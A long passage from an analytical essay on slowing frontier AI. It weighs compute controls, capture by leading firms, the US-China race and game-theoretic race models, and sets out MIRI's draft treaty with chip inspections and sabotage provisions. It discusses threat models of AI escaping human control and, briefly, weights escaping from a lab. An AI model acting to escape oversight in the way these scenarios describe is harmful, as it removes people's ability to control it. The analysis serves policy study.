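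Some proposals would put the world's supply of AI chips under strict control. Whoever ran such a system would be very powerful, because the controls would have to be severe and so much of the economy would depend on the chips. If governments set it up while democracy was in decline, the people in charge might use it to make their rule permanent. The specialist thinks that this could be worse than extinction if it involved enough suffering, and that strict control would probably add more risk than it removed.

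Supporters of control reply that governments already restrict uranium without becoming tyrannies. The specialist thinks the comparison fails because uranium has only two main uses, bombs and electricity, so inspectors can track the uranium without monitoring everyone who uses electricity. AI chips can do almost any kind of computing, so inspectors could identify forbidden uses only by looking at what people do with the chips. The specialist spent months searching for a technical way to detect only the dangerous uses without invading everyone else's privacy, and concluded that there probably isn't one. They still support some export controls, and rules that make sellers check who their customers are.

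One reply, based on Barnett's figures, is that if training a frontier model takes at least 10,000 chips, inspectors need to watch only the largest data centres and can leave everyone else alone. This works fairly well now, but it may not for long. If the computing power needed for a given ability keeps halving every eight months, a training run that takes 100,000 of today's chips will take about 1,600 of them in four years. Inspectors would have to watch many more buildings each year or let some dangerous training go ahead. MIRI's draft treaty also accepts that once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments must control how models are run as well as how they are trained. Inspectors would then have to watch ordinary users too, as the specialist fears.

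Under the simple formula for the value of delay, a two-year pause lowers the risk by nine percentage points if the starting risk is 20 per cent and r is 0.3. Suppose the agency that enforces the pause has a 1 per cent chance each year of being used to impose a permanent tyranny, and that this would be as bad as extinction. The added risk would cancel out the benefit of the pause in a little over nine years. The 1 per cent is made up, but a control system that outlives its purpose could clearly do more harm than the pause did good.

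However, power may also concentrate if governments do nothing. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, warns that a leading company that automated its research could keep far better models for itself than anyone else had. IFP says the company might then gain great economic power, or a large advantage in hacking and persuasion. In its *Summary*, MIRI compares several possible futures and prefers one in which governments build an "off switch", the means to monitor AI development and halt it. MIRI argues that if countries built it together, it would lower the risk of war and help to prevent permanent authoritarian rule.

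MIRI's argument supports control shared by several governments better than control by one, since governments that distrust each other have a reason to watch for abuse. A purely national pause would lack that check. It might also exempt the armed forces, and the government would then keep developing the technology it had forbidden to everyone else.

### Incumbents and capture

The leading AI companies might also gain power from a restriction. After Amodei published his September essay, the heads of several of them said they supported some kind of slowdown, and smaller developers were suspicious. WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, a report from the US public radio network NPR, quotes several of these developers. David Bellamy works at the Institute of Foundation Models, which is backed by the United Arab Emirates. He estimates that its model is about six months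 behind the best, and said that in an industry-wide freeze, whoever has the strongest model today would dominate the market. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, said a privately coordinated slowdown would "lock in the advantage" of the few companies with the most computing power, money and customers. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, expected smaller competitors to sell themselves to the leaders or go out of business.

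This is nearly the opposite of the complaint that a restriction uses up the leader's lead, and a single rule is unlikely to have both effects. If a pause applied only above a fixed level, Bellamy's institute could use the pause to catch up. A freeze that held every developer at its current level would keep his institute six months behind and preserve a careful leader's lead. Advocates who want to protect such a leader should therefore expect fair objections from small developers.

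Lost competition adds to existential risk if the winning companies become strong enough to write their own rules. Otherwise it is mainly an economic harm, and a race between fewer companies might even be easier to slow down. Some customers already accuse the leading companies of trying to write their own rules. On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they accuse the companies of illegally agreeing to slow down, mostly through public statements their leaders made on the day of Amodei's essay, and of making subscriptions less valuable. Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver that would let companies discuss safety. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer,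 Nick Rowley, used the advocates' own argument, saying AI "could kill us all" if powerful companies control its safety through private, self-serving agreements.

The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Their case is therefore a reason to prefer a public law to a private promise. It was still at an early stage in November. *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026) describes SpaceXAI's attempt to leave the joint case and go to arbitration. The judge has since refused to let the company separate itself, according to *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026).

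Public laws can go wrong too. One critic of AI regulation compares the licensing of models with the National Environmental Policy Act of 1970, which makes US federal agencies study a project's environmental effects before approving it. The act was a victory for the environmental movement and one of the most powerful laws of its kind. The critic says it now holds back clean energy, because oil and gas projects have exemptions that wind and solar farms lack, and because compliance costs hurt a start-up far more than they hurt Shell. Governments also restricted civilian nuclear power stations but still built nuclear weapons. The critic expects AI laws to go the same way, since governments tend to favour well-organised groups and neglect harm that falls abroad or after the next election.

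In the discussion that followed, a supporter of regulation agreed that it often goes badly, but compared it to surgery on a patient who will probably die otherwise. They said they wanted a few specific rules, not more regulation in general. Another participant answered that this makes sense to people who put the chance of catastrophe above 80 per cent, but that someone who puts it at 10 per cent might reasonably fear that the same rules would lead to tyranny, or to governments that are worse at alignment than companies.

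Choosing the right rules would help, but companies would still try to influence how officials apply them. The AI Futures Project expects companies to press outside assessors to call their models safe, and admits that an institution able to resist that pressure is hard to build. A bad system of assessments might also displace simpler rules that are harder to game. A limit on computing power leaves less to argue about, although companies could still lobby over where to set it.

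### What good design can fix

Five features that advocates might ask for would each reduce some of these dangers, and most would make another one worse:

| Feature | Danger it reduces | Danger it may increase |
|---|---|---|
| The same rule for every frontier developer | Slowing only a careful company | Entrenching the leaders, if the rule keeps everyone in place |
| A trigger stated in advance | Officials favouring or punishing particular companies | Concealment, because companies know which test result to avoid |
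| Coverage of both training and chips | A jump in progress when the pause ends | Concentration of power |
| An end date | Controls that outlive their purpose | A jump in progress, if the limit ends all at once |
| Independent review | Concealment, and capture by companies or officials | Capture of the reviewers themselves |

Some of the conflicts have partial solutions. A law could relax its limits in stages over a year or two before the end date, so that companies don't all start their largest training runs in the same week. Reviewers could choose their own tests and keep them secret, even if the law states openly what level of danger triggers a restriction.

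None of the five features resolves the objection about concentrated power. An end date and an independent reviewer restrain a government only as long as it obeys the law, and a government that wanted to rule permanently would ignore both. Sharing control among several countries might help, but they would first have to agree to it. Otherwise, the only protection is to build less of the control system and accept that governments will be less able to stop a dangerous project. IFP leans toward this approach, advising against creating any regulatory body that is likely to be misused. Instead of a slowdown, it recommends for now transparency, more expertise in government and research into verification.

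## The objection that slowing down hands the lead to China

Even a well-designed American restriction binds only the companies American law can reach, and opponents of a slowdown argue that China would keep going. The first country to build superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a superiority in weapons, hacking and industry that no rival could resist. If the United States slowed down and China didn't, that advantage might go to a government Americans trust less, or to less careful developers. A system that escaped human control would threaten everyone wherever it was built, so an American slowdown would barely delay the danger. If humans did keep control, the Chinese government might decide how everyone else lived.

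Someone who believes that AI might kill everyone and that more time would help can still raise this objection if they doubt that American restrictions would gain any useful time.

President Trump puts the objection more crudely, because he doesn't accept that the danger is serious. On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei called for pacing, Trump told reporters in Ireland that the United States was leading China in AI. "Frankly, I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins," he said, according to Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). He conceded that the government could set some guardrails but named none, and he blamed "negative forces" for raising "things that won't happen". A day later he called the warnings "a hoax" in a phone call with Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports.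 David Sacks told Amodei that a company frightened by its own unreleased models should slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". But a company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals, just as the administration fears the country would.

Amodei himself warned in his September essay of "grave danger" to America and other countries if China got ahead (quoted in TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*). According to Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026), he accepts that the size of the American lead limits how far democracies can slow down without China. So he and Trump disagree about how much of its lead America can safely give up, and about whether there is a good reason to give up any of it.

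Beijing rejected the calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that confrontation and malicious competition would only disrupt the global governance of AI. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the state newspaper Global Times, which called Amodei's proposal an attempt to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology". Amodei had described China's success as a danger to the world, so Chinese officials' dislike of his plan isn't surprising, and it is weak evidence about whether they would slow down under an agreement they had helped to write.

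### How large the lead is

Almost all estimates of how long China would need to catch up are indirect. People measure computing power, chip production or test results, then convert the figures into months or years.

The estimates based on computing power are the most favourable to the United States. Scott Alexander estimates in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025) that America has about ten times as much computing power as China, which he takes to be a lead of one to two years. He also cites an IFP projection that America would add 31 times as much computing power as China during 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, but only ten times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that China was "several years behind" in making frontier chips in quantity, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

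Comparisons of the models themselves have suggested a much smaller gap. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. The figures come from Stanford's AI Index and compare the best model from each country on a website where people vote for the better of two answers. These votes may miss a large difference in the ability to automate AI research, because few voters ask for that. The comparison also ended in early 2025. By September 2026, Alberto thought that two American companies dominated the frontier and that China was so far behind that the West could pace development without losing its lead.

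Forecasts based on chips have been wrong before. The newsletter post *Regulate or Compete?* argued in 2023 that American export controls "all but guarantee" that China would lack the chips to train the next generation of models. Within two years, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released models that competed with good American ones. The post may still have been right that America could adopt some safety rules without losing its lead to China, but it overstated how certain the chip shortage was.

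It also matters what a country is ahead in. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a small advantage in a frontier model turns into military domination, and why the discussion seems to leave out manufacturing, energy and engineering talent. Alexander believes China's strategy depends on these. Observers call it "fast follow": China accepts that its models will be a year or two behind, spends about a decade catching up in chip production, and tries to put its weaker models into factories, drones and robots sooner than America does. He says most Chinese leaders don't really believe in superintelligence, because if they did, a lag of one or two years would alarm them.

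### What a slowdown would cost

Suppose the American lead is only six months. A rule that slows American progress by 5 per cent for two years would shorten the lead by 5 per cent of 24 months, or 1.2 months, leaving 4.8 months. If the government had stopped every American developer for as long as the June order kept Fable 5 offline, the lead would have shrunk by less than three weeks. But a one-year halt would leave the United States six months behind if no rival slowed down.

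That halt would also delay the next dangerous system by only six months, rather than twelve. After six months China would reach the point where the Americans had stopped, and the frontier would start advancing again.

These figures assume that China can keep up its present pace without a leader to follow, which is doubtful. Alexander says most advances in one country quickly spread to the other or are stolen by it. A follower can read published research, hire people who have worked for the leader and train its models on the answers of better ones. It also avoids wasting chips on ideas the leader has already tried without success. If China has a tenth of America's computing power and still stays only a year or two behind, it is probably getting a lot of such help.

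Under the square-root rule in Gan's scenario, a country with a tenth of America's computing power would move at about a third of the American pace if it had to rely on its own research. In the one-year halt example, China would still catch up during the first six months by copying, but would then advance by only about two months' worth of ordinary American progress in the second six. The United States would end the year two months behind instead of six, and the world would have gained about ten months.

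However, a country that is behind could speed up if it saw a chance to win. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find little public sign that China is currently racing to superintelligence, but they warn that it may start if it becomes convinced that there is a race. An American halt has never been tried. It might persuade Chinese leaders that they could win, but it might also persuade them that the danger is real.

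A month of lead also matters more when AI progress is faster. By the end of Gan's scenario, progress is so fast that a country three months behind would have only half the leader's capability. Losing 1.2 months might therefore matter little today but a great deal once AI does most of the research. This is a problem for advocates who want to save the slowdown for that period, because that is also when a country that slows down alone loses the most ground.

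### Whether safety rules are big enough to matter

Alexander argues that the safety laws under discussion in 2025 would have far too little effect to decide the race with China. The ones he considers, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a federal proposal by Dean Ball, would require the largest companies to publish their safety policies and the rules their models follow, protect whistleblowers, test whether models could help cause mass casualties, and report dangerous results to the government.

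He estimates the cost of the tests from the budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that already run similar ones. He guesses that they spend about $5 million and $15 million a year, and that a company might pay $25 million for the same work. He thinks training GPT-6 would cost at least $25 billion, so the tests would add 0.1 per cent. People at AI companies told him the figure was closer to 1 per cent once delay and added complexity were included. He allows another 1 per cent for the next set of demands, such as outside audits and tracking the location of chips. With that 2 per cent added, America could train a model about 9.8 times as large as China's best instead of ten times.

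If a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years, a reduction from 10 to 9.8 shortens the lead by three to six days. Alexander admits that his estimate of the cost might be ten times too low, and that there might be ten such rules. If both were true, the cost of training would double, which by the same conversion would shorten the lead by about four to seven months. He agrees that costs on this scale could change the outcome of a close race.

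He doubts that safety rules would slow America down relative to China at all. SB 53 requires companies to report how they protect unreleased model weights, and better protection would keep out Chinese spies as well as stop a rogue AI from escaping. If chips were tracked, they would be harder to smuggle. If a small accident happened with no rules in place, it might cause a panic and much harsher laws. He thinks people worried about China should pay more attention to laws such as the Colorado AI Act of 2024, which requires schools, hospitals and businesses to assess every year whether the AI they use discriminates. He thinks China is most likely to win in the use of AI, which such laws discourage.

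None of this applies to a full pause, which would forbid training runs rather than add 1 per cent to their cost. Alexander deals with pauses separately, pointing out that most people who want one, including PauseAI, want other countries to join. However, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would begin with a pause in the United States and require the government to seek agreements with other countries. Alexander also thinks stricter rules could one day slow America substantially, perhaps in the 2030s, when China may have enough chips of its own. He thinks the objection about China would be reasonable then.

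Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, goes further and claims that deregulation harms national security itself. He calls giving up safety rules to win the race the "Regulation Sacrifice", and argues that its supporters are wrong to expect a lasting lead, because rivals catch up within months. He also disputes their assumption that rules hold back innovation, since clear rules can reduce uncertainty and attract investment. Nor does he accept that speed brings security, because a lack of rules lets disinformation and the expertise to make biological weapons spread, and may end with systems nobody can control. He uses the term "mutually assured deregulation" for the result of each country loosening its rules out of fear of the others.

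A supporter of deregulation can answer parts of this well. If a lead disappears within months, America could lose first place through even a short delay. Abiri can reply that such a brief lead isn't worth much, but that fails if a few weeks' lead is decisive once AI starts to improve itself. As he notes, much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules. Carmakers that had to cut emissions could still sell cars, whereas a company under a training pause can't make its next product. American rules also don't stop a Chinese company from publishing a model that helps terrorists. Abiri's case therefore supports testing, reporting and liability much better than it supports a halt.

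### Models of a race

Several researchers have asked how the race to build AI affects the care that competitors take, a question the objection leaves out by treating the danger as something a country may reach sooner or later. In *Racing to the precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman imagine teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. More safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest value of skill minus safety wins, and the chance of disaster is one minus the winner's safety. A team scores 1 if it wins without a disaster, 1 − e if another team does, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e stands for enmity, and when e is 1, a team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

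Suppose there are two teams that know each other's skill. The leader is ahead by an amount Δ and chooses safety s. To overtake, the follower has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. It gains from doing so if s − Δ is larger than (1 − e)s, which is what it would score on average by letting the leader win. The highest level of safety the leader can choose without being overtaken is therefore

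s = Δ / e

or 1, if Δ is larger than e. With a lead of 0.25 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If the lead doubles, or enmity halves, the leader can afford complete safety. If enmity rises to 1, the chance of disaster is 75 per cent.

This gives some support to people who want America to stay ahead, because a larger lead leaves more room for safety. But the race becomes more dangerous the more each side fears the other's victory, so talk of a "grave danger" from China may add to the risk. Armstrong and his colleagues also find that adding teams can make a disaster more likely, and that teams tend to take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities.

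The same rules apply if a government forces safety on the leader alone. If the lead stays at 0.25 and enmity at 0.5, and a law requires the leader to choose a safety level of 0.8, the follower wins with a level of just under 0.55, so the chance of disaster falls from 50 to about 45 per cent. The follower can be more careful than the leader was before the law because its opponent is slower. But the leader's expected score falls from 0.5 to about 0.28, since it gets only half a point for a safe world that its rival controls. In this example, someone who cared only about avoiding disaster would welcome the law, and someone who shared the leader's view of its rival would oppose it.

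This result assumes that both sides are equally good at turning effort into safety. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a similar assumption in its model of a race between the United States and China to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. In the model, the chance that AGI turns out misaligned is e^(−λτ), where e is the mathematical constant, τ is time and λ is how fast developers learn to make AGI safe. Both countries have the same λ, so neither is more careless than the other. The paper suggests changing the model to let each country choose how much to spend on safety, which would make the risk depend on who wins.

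Researchers have studied competition between companies in more detail. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. With more firms, each puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though the expected harm to them from reaching AGI outweighs the expected benefit. In a UChicago Harris article (2026), Dziuda explains that a firm may as well try to win because a catastrophe would hurt it whether or not it took part. Giving every firm more resources always speeds up AGI, and makes it safer when there are few firms but more dangerous when there are many.

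One of their findings contradicts the usual objection about China. If a firm can convincingly commit to going slower and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down too, because they are under less pressure. If countries behaved the same way, an American slowdown would lead China to ease off rather than rush ahead. But the model is about firms, which can bind themselves through contracts and laws. Chinese officials know that the next American president can drop a promise made by this one.

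Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in a race between countries: a rival may win it, it may lead to war, and humanity may lose control of AI. They see a danger of war partly because states have in the past attacked a rival before it became too strong. If superintelligence would give America a decisive advantage, China would have a strong reason to prevent that, for example by sabotaging data centres or moving against Taiwan, where companies make a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either government would start a war over something it still regards as science fiction, but they think this could change if one side's AI was visibly improving itself. So anyone who argues against slowing down on the grounds that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage also has to explain why China would let America get it.

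### Whether the two aims conflict

Someone can consistently want both slower AI development and an American lead, though critics accuse people such as Amodei of contradicting themselves by wanting both. A lead is an amount of time, and a country can use some of it and still be ahead. The aims conflict only if the slowdown would leave a smaller lead than the person wants to keep.

Amodei passes this test if the lead is as long as Alexander thinks. He wants companies to wait a few months at particular stages, and he accepts that the lead limits how long America can do this by itself. Someone who wants a one-year halt in America alone and also insists that it stay ahead fails the test if the lead is six months. Sanders and Casar could end up in this position, since the pause in their bill has no fixed length. They would have to get other countries to join in time or accept that America might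 fall behind. People who don't care which country is ahead are consistent.

Bauschard agrees that America can't simply stop while China continues, but he challenges Amodei with a question. If AI will become powerful enough to outweigh every other source of national strength, why assume that the United States will still control it? Amodei has to answer that control is possible with enough care and time. That view is coherent, but the value of the American lead then depends on whether America takes that care.

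Advocates of a slowdown propose three main ways to keep the lead or to stop worrying about it.

### Spending the lead on safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that America should compete fiercely to get ahead because "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". At the critical moment, he wrote, America could "cash in" part of the lead by spending the time on alignment. He also expected that it could use its strong position to set up an international safety regime.

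Rendall and colleagues object that this plan requires China to let America reach superintelligence first, and then either to accept American terms or to lose a confrontation without doing more damage than America could bear. It also requires an American government that wants to use the lead to improve safety. They write that the Trump administration has announced that it wants global dominance in AI but has shown little concern about alignment. A monopoly on superintelligence could also help an American leader become a dictator.

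The lead over China doesn't belong to any one company. If OpenAI and Anthropic are close together at the frontier, neither can spend six months on safety without being overtaken by the other, even if every Chinese company is a year behind. America can use its lead for safety work only if all of its leading developers slow down together, which requires a law or a firm agreement between them. The China objection is therefore a better argument against a long halt than against a short restriction that applies to all of them.

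If America had a six-month lead and wanted to keep two months of it as a margin, it could delay by four months. By the simple formula for the value of delay, that would lower a 20 per cent risk by about two percentage points if r is 0.3, and by nearly six if r is 1. That reduction is worth having, but much smaller than most supporters of a halt hope for. It also depends on officials knowing how long the lead is and on Chinese spies not stealing the newest model during the delay.

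### Widening the lead with chip controls

If the lead is too short, the United States could try to lengthen it by slowing China down. In October 2022 it restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and it tightened those controls several times. In April 2025 it banned the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to comply with the earlier rules. Since then the government has repeatedly loosened the controls. By October 2026, according to Rendall and colleagues, it allowed Nvidia to ship the more powerful H200 to China under certain conditions. They take this as a sign that the United States isn't consistently racing, despite what the president says.

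Alexander thinks chip sales matter far more to America's lead than any safety rule. IFP projected in 2025 that letting China buy one of Nvidia's best chips would shrink America's advantage in new computing power from between ten and thirty times China's to about twice. If the countries' total computing power eventually reached that ratio, America would lose 8 to 17 months of its lead, by Alexander's conversion, compared with three to six days from safety rules. The projection was for a newer chip than the H200, and the government has attached conditions to H200 sales, so the actual loss should be smaller.

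Stricter enforcement of export controls could instead lengthen America's lead. Much of China's supply of chips has come through smugglers, especially in Singapore and Malaysia, and the office that is supposed to stop them has about $50 million a year to spend. If America had 31 times China's computing power instead of ten times, the same conversion would add another six months to a year to its lead. That would offset quite a long slowdown, although the totals would take several years of purchases to change that much.

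Alexander also sees inconsistency on the other side. He says some of the people who oppose safety rules because of China also support selling it chips, and he names Sacks as an example. The June order makes the contrast clearer, because the government used export controls to stop British customers and Anthropic's own foreign staff from using an American model while it was letting Chinese companies buy American chips.

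Supporters of chip sales say China will have less reason to develop its own chips if it can buy American ones. Alexander replies that China wants to be self-sufficient anyway, and will use the imported chips while it learns to make its own. He seems right that China won't give up its chip industry in exchange for a supply that the US can cut off. It is harder to tell whether export controls have sped up China's efforts.

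Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, gives the best case against the controls in *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review. He says they have cost chip companies hundreds of billions of dollars, pushed Huawei to rebuild the whole supply chain inside China, and blocked progress towards common safety rules, which cannot work without Chinese participation. He partly blames people worried about AI safety, who helped to popularise the idea of controlling AI through chips and then, in his view, wrongly turned it against a single country. Triolo also thinks the controls make a conflict over Taiwan more likely, because Beijing might act if it believed American companies were about to reach AGI with Taiwanese chips.

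The study by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggests another possible drawback. If extra resources make firms safer when there are few firms, a Chinese developer that is short of chips may cut back on safety first. Their result concerns a change in every firm's resources, so it may not hold when only one side loses resources.

Chip controls are still the most practical choice for someone who wants a modest slowdown and an American lead, because they can add more time to that lead than the slowdown takes away. They are much less suited to someone who wants a long pause, because a long pause needs China's agreement and Chinese officials resent the controls.

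### Denying that anyone can win

The remaining approach is to deny that being first would be an advantage. If nobody can control superintelligence, the country that builds it loses along with everyone else. Yudkowsky and Soares put this view in the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Rendall and colleagues are less certain, saying only that a superintelligence that escaped control might itself become dominant.

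On this view, it is false that "whoever wins AI wins" or that America has to hurry. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes the common argument that "if we don't build it, they will". In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. But if a race would probably kill both sides, each would rather hold back as long as the other did too, so the problem is whether each can trust the other to do so.

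How far this helps depends on the probabilities. Suppose America would have an 80 per cent chance of keeping control of superintelligence if it built it first, which fits the upper end of Hinton's estimate. Someone who thinks a world under Chinese control would be half as good as one under American control should then keep the lead, even if China were certain to build superintelligence safely. If America's chance were only 10 per cent, the same person should hand over the lead as soon as China's chance was above 20 per cent. Amodei can't make much use of this approach, because he believes that companies can build very powerful AI safely. Yudkowsky and Soares can use it, but they expect China to lose control as well.

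If superintelligence would be equally uncontrollable in either country, America has no reason to race, but an American halt wouldn't make anyone safe either. It would only delay the disaster until a Chinese company built the system, which would take roughly the length of America's lead, or somewhat longer if China depends on American research. People who are most certain that nobody can win the race therefore need China to stop even more than Amodei does.

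## Whether restraint can be made mutual

If only the United States halted development, a Chinese company might build the dangerous AI instead, so most advocates of a long pause want an agreement that binds both countries and, before long, every other country that could build advanced AI. Under such an agreement, neither government would have to fear falling behind, provided it could detect cheating by the other in time to respond.

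### Four possible futures

MIRI's case for an agreement starts from a comparison of futures by Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. In the future they call Light-Touch, which is close to the present, private companies go on developing AI with little interference. In a US National Project, the American government races to build the most powerful systems and uses them to control AI development everywhere. Under a Threat of Sabotage, countries hold each other back by threatening to damage any rival project that gets too far. In Off Switch and Halt, countries build the technical and legal means to stop frontier development, and later use them. Barnett and Scher rate four risks in each future:

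| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Permanent tyranny or other bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These are the judgements of Barnett and Scher, who favour a halt, and the low ratings in the first row assume that it holds. They admit that a halt would be difficult to bring about and isn't a complete strategy, since researchers would still have to solve alignment before anyone could safely end it.

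### What MIRI's draft would limit

In November 2025, MIRI published its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under Article I, each country promises not to build superintelligence, and to stop anyone on its territory from working towards it. Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It also treats any unauthorised training above the treaty's limits as an attempt to build such a system, so nobody has to prove what the developers intended.

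Article III creates an Executive Council whose only members at first are the United States and China. They act by consensus, and either can veto the decisions of a technical body that runs the agreement day to day. In an emergency, the head of that body can change the limits at once, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it.

Article IV bans training runs of more than 10^24 operations, which is a tenth of the threshold in Sanders and Casar's bill and less than DeepSeek used for its V3 model. A company with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach the limit in just over a day. Between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, a developer needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who can examine all the code and data. People may keep using existing models, but may not train them further with more than 10^23 operations. Safety researchers would have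 more freedom than under the American bill, since they could still retrain existing models on a small scale.

Articles V to VII deal with chips, and Articles VIII and IX restrict research. MIRI's researchers concede that banning research is normally a bad idea, but they estimate that the computing power needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds every year. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the requirement about sevenfold on its own, as much as two ordinary years of progress. Another such invention could make the limit on training useless with hardly any warning. The draft therefore bans work on better general training methods, on training across many small sites and on more efficient AI chips, but allows AI research for particular uses such as medical diagnosis.

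### How governments would check

Within 120 days, every country would have to declare each group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners could keep their chips but might have to move them into a monitored building. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. This is practical for now because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print them.

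In its draft, MIRI expects intelligence agencies to find a data centre with 10,000 H100s fairly easily, from its size, heat and electricity use. It is unclear whether they could find 1,000 chips, and groups of fewer than 100 would be hard to find. But sixteen H100s would need two years to reach the banned amount of training, so a serious cheat would have to hide many more chips or find a way to train one model across scattered sites. The draft therefore forbids research on that kind of training.

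Inspectors also have to know what the declared chips are doing. They could install cameras, measure electricity use and rerun a sample of the work the owner reported. Training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slow cables would let a company serve its customers but not train. If inspectors still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. Monitoring devices inside the chips might eventually replace most visits, but MIRI expects it to take another two to five years to make them secure against governments.

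Research is harder to check than chips. The leading AI companies employ perhaps 5,000 technical staff, and MIRI thinks only a few hundred are critical to frontier work. Officials could interview them, track where they work and place auditors in the riskiest organisations. Article X protects whistleblowers and offers them asylum. But according to the draft, a few people working on a different approach to AI with ordinary computers might escape notice.

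### What happens on a breach

A country that suspects another of cheating first asks it for an explanation, which Article XI requires within five days. The Executive Council may then order a surprise inspection, and the suspected country must open the site within 24 hours. If the Council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, make the offender give up chips or call for sanctions.

The Council can act only if both its members agree, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of its own territory or a finding against itself. Doing so would look suspicious, and the other country could still rely on its own spies and satellites. But enforcement between the two would ultimately depend on Article XII, which requires no vote.

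Article XII lets any member with credible evidence take "Protective Actions" against a project to build superintelligence, including hacking it, seizing its chips or bombing its data centre. The member should normally try sanctions first. It has to explain publicly what it is attacking and why, and stop once the threat has gone. The other members promise not to retaliate.

The treaty thus still includes Barnett and Scher's Threat of Sabotage. The precedents MIRI cites include Stuxnet, the computer virus that wrecked Iranian centrifuges in 2010, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. Unlike Iran, the United States and China have nuclear weapons, and neither could launch an air strike on the other and count on it to keep a promise not to retaliate.

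The last three articles let the technical body test new models, let the Council amend the treaty, and let members leave. A country that leaves must give a year's notice and remove or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb despite sanctions, so the draft mentions stronger measures, such as switches that would let the United States and China shut down each other's data centres.

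MIRI acknowledges that the agreement would mean giving up useful AI, end the American lead, hurt industry and risk exposing secrets to foreign inspectors. It might also have to last for decades. MIRI accepts these drawbacks because it considers even a 10 per cent chance of extinction unacceptable.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project would let AI advance much further before pausing it. As Gan summarises its Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They pause frontier development in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart it in 2040. The checks during the pause resemble MIRI's. Each country declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and companies train models only in audited clusters. Research also becomes transparent.

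The later start under Plan A means that models as good as top human experts would already exist by 2035, and a government could cheat by using them for forbidden research. Inspectors would therefore have to watch how people used models, which MIRI hopes to avoid by stopping earlier. But the later start would also give alignment researchers far better AI to help them, and governments would have had six years to practise inspections.

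### Why an agreement may have a limited life

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan works out how long two rivals would keep to a pause. His model has a leader and a follower that is six months behind. At first the follower makes 81 per cent of its progress by copying the leader. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because it has less left to copy as it gets closer.

At each review date, both governments choose whether to keep pausing or to resume development in secret. Gan gives each result a value, which is the same for both countries:

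| Result for a country | Value |
|---|---|
| It cheats, and the other doesn't respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It keeps waiting while the other advances | 0.6 |

Without inspections this is a prisoner's dilemma, so both countries race and get 1.0. Inspections help because a country that discovers cheating in time can restart its own programme, which leaves the cheat in an ordinary race worth 1.0. If inspectors have a chance p of catching a cheat in time, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2p on average. Once p reaches about 32 per cent, cheating is no better than the 2.5 from pausing, so inspectors can deter cheats without catching most of them.

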